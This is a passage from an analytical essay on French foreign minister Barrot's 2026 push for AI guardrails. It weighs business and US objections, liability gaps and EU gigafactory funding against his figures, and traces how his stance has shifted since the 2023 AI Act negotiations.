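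Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on who it applies to. A limit on everyone would tend to keep Europe behind, while a limit on only the most capable models would give European developers time to catch up. The costs of testing requirements that cover every developer are also hardest on small ones, so a threshold that exempts them matters more to competition than the number of tests.

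### Objections from business and Washington

MEDEF's published position is more moderate than its audience's support for deregulation might suggest. MEDEF's *Intelligence artificielle : 10 propositions pour réussir* (2025) calls the risks of AI "contrôlables" (controllable) and says they cannot justify missing its economic potential. It describes the AI Act as a first step on ethics and on limiting how people use AI. None of its ten main proposals includes weaker testing duties. The exemptions MEDEF most wants are from environmental and planning rules for new data centres. But MEDEF published the report in February 2025, before the Act's duties for advanced models applied, and its members may since have changed their minds.

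According to FW.MEDIA, the business leaders who spoke straight after Barrot mostly had other complaints: too few orders for European products, fragmented markets and slow public decisions. Frédéric Mazzella, co-president of the start-up association France Digitale, said individual companies could not be expected to carry Europe's industrial policy, because a company that buys European bears the cost while the benefits spread across the economy. According to The National, Laurent Solly, co-founder of the AI company Advanced Machine Intelligence, said at the same event that everyone knew the problems but nobody had taken a decision.

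FW.MEDIA lists unstable rules among the barriers that reports on Europe have identified for years. Postponing the high-risk rules gave companies more time, but the change penalised those that had prepared early.

Contrepoints argues more broadly that officials who impose rules before a product exists overestimate visible dangers and ignore lost opportunities. They have to answer for accidents they failed to prevent, but not for companies that never started. This bias is real, but the article's figures do not show that AI rules caused Europe's lag. It cites the Draghi report on European competitiveness, which found that no EU company worth more than €100 billion had been created from scratch in fifty years. The AI Act dates from 2024, so it cannot explain a record that long.

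Contrepoints also accepts that markets need predictable law and defined responsibilities, but it objects to rules that come before any attempt to innovate. That would be a strong objection to licensing research, but a weaker one to testing a finished frontier model before release.

The Trump administration dismisses alarm about AI safety and rejected France's proposed G7 testing group partly because it feared unnecessary bureaucracy. Yet earlier in 2026 it blocked launches by OpenAI and Anthropic, and in June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models. It seems willing to delay or restrict a product when it makes the decision itself. Developers may find it harder to plan for an order that could come at any time than for a test with a known deadline.

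### Objections that the rules are too weak

Other critics fear that guardrails would constrain companies too little. They include CeSIA and the four members of the European Parliament who pointed to the AI Act's gap on testing.

Barrot wanted AI held to account, but none of his four principles requires developers to pay for damage. A company could evaluate its model, monitor it and report an incident promptly without compensating the victim. The Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so victims rely mainly on national law and general rules on defective products.

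Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause without making every company wait, so someone worried about delay might prefer it to testing. But a developer cannot compensate for damage far larger than its assets, and a victim must first find out whose model was responsible, which Hugging Face did only when OpenAI contacted it. Monitoring and incident reporting would make liability claims easier to bring, so liability and these measures work better together. Amodei's November plan combines them, and in the Paris Call governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage.

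### Whether Europe can catch up

Barrot cited Europe's spending on computing power as evidence that it could catch up. According to ABC Color, Europe was mobilising up to €200 billion to obtain 19 AI factories and five gigafactories. That total matches InvestAI, a general AI investment plan that the European Commission announced in February 2025, but only part of that money was meant for gigafactories.

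The number of gigafactories was already out of date, because on 30 July, four weeks before the speech, the EU had invited bids for up to seven. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes the increase to strong interest in an earlier round. Up to four would be medium-sized, with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each, and up to three would be larger, with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven go ahead, they will have at least 600,000 chips in total.

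| | Barrot's figures, as reported | The Commission's call |
|---|---|---|
| AI factories | 19 | 19 already in the network, outside the call |
| Gigafactories | 5 | Up to 7 |
| Money | Up to €200 billion | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private |

*EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) puts the total at more than €30 billion, less than a sixth of Barrot's figure. Much of that money is uncertain. Open Future reports that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Further EU money depends on the next long-term budget.

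The upper limits help explain the €10 billion. The EU would contribute up to €500 million to each medium-sized site and €1 billion to each large one, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. At those limits, seven sites could receive €5 billion from the EU, and equal national contributions would bring public funding to €10 billion. The firm commitment and the matching national money amount to about a fifth of that total.

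The National reports that five American companies expected to invest $450 billion in AI in 2026 alone. The whole gigafactory programme, spread over several years, comes to less than 8% of that. In June the French government announced €655 million for AI, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called derisory beside the American figures. With differences this large, a few weeks of testing would be unlikely to decide whether Europe catches up.

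The programme has also run late for reasons unrelated to safety. Bids were due on 12 November, but the deadline for the large sites moved to 3 December and then to 30 December, and the medium-sized sites have until 4 February 2027. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the November postponement "very regrettable" and said member states had asked for time to organise financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The Commission had expected four or five participants in the earlier round but received 77 proposals. Construction should begin in 2027, and each site should start operating within 18 months of signing its contract.

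### Barrot's earlier position

Barrot has not always wanted stricter duties for advanced models. As digital minister in late 2023, he defended France's position in the final AI Act negotiations. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of strict legal duties for foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products.

Barrot told the French Senate that the government had clearly favoured European innovation because Europe was behind the big technology companies, according to Euractiv's *Conflict de interese în Franța*. He argued that building European leaders in AI was the best protection France could offer its citizens, authors and journalists. Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly said that Mistral and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had joined the company, had influenced the government and tried to weaken its stance. Barrot denied that France was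 speaking for private interests.

The final Act nevertheless set binding duties for the most advanced models, including evaluation and incident reporting. The measures Barrot recommended in August 2026 were therefore close to those France had resisted putting into law, though he did not say whether they should be binding.

Barrot also continued to favour capacity over regulation. El Balad reports, in indirect speech, that he said "they" had criticised Europe's old regulatory logic. The original French was probably "we". If so, he was one of the critics, and his praise for the shift is consistent with what he said in 2023. The EU's decision to postpone the high-risk rules fits the same preference, because it relieved many companies but kept the duties on the most advanced models.

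The July incidents are the best-supported explanation for his new emphasis on safety, because KultureGeek reports that he used them to illustrate the danger. They cannot be the whole explanation, since he had represented France at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when France was still resisting the duties. His move from digital minister to foreign minister may also matter, because his job is now to deal with cross-border threats rather than promote an industry, and France was about to chair the UN Security Council. Another possible reason is that developers such as Mistral now face European duties, so France gains if their foreign competitors face similar ones. None of the press accounts quotes Barrot giving either of the last two reasons.

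### The "third way"

The United States and China do not closely fit the two extremes between which Barrot placed Europe, AI without guardrails and AI of censorship. American states have passed safety laws and the federal government has blocked launches, while China's binding rules cover data and algorithms as well as content. Europe stands out more for its law, which sets rules for the most advanced models across 27 countries without requiring approval before sale.

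Economy minister Roland Lescure made a similar case in the lower house. He said regulation elsewhere ranged from the "Far West" (Wild West) to complete nonsense, and that France had to invent its own model, according to an Assemblée nationale record. In November, Macron also promised a framework that would not reject innovation, but he was more willing than Barrot to impose bans. He said that if an AI was bad, the system had to change "jusqu'à l'interdire" (to the point of banning it), RFJ reports.

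The third way is less convincing as a route to independence. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the gigafactories obtain chips, so Washington could still restrict a critical component. Alternatively, von der Leyen argues that Europe can succeed by using AI in factories, hospitals and farms, even if others build the leading models. That is more realistic than matching American spending, but it makes prompt access to foreign models more important.

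After the June cut-off, the French government told the Assemblée nationale that the American model was extremely dangerous, either because someone might use it against France or because France might lose access to it. Guardrails address the danger of hostile use, but they would increase the danger of losing access if they were slow or unpredictable enough to make developers avoid Europe.
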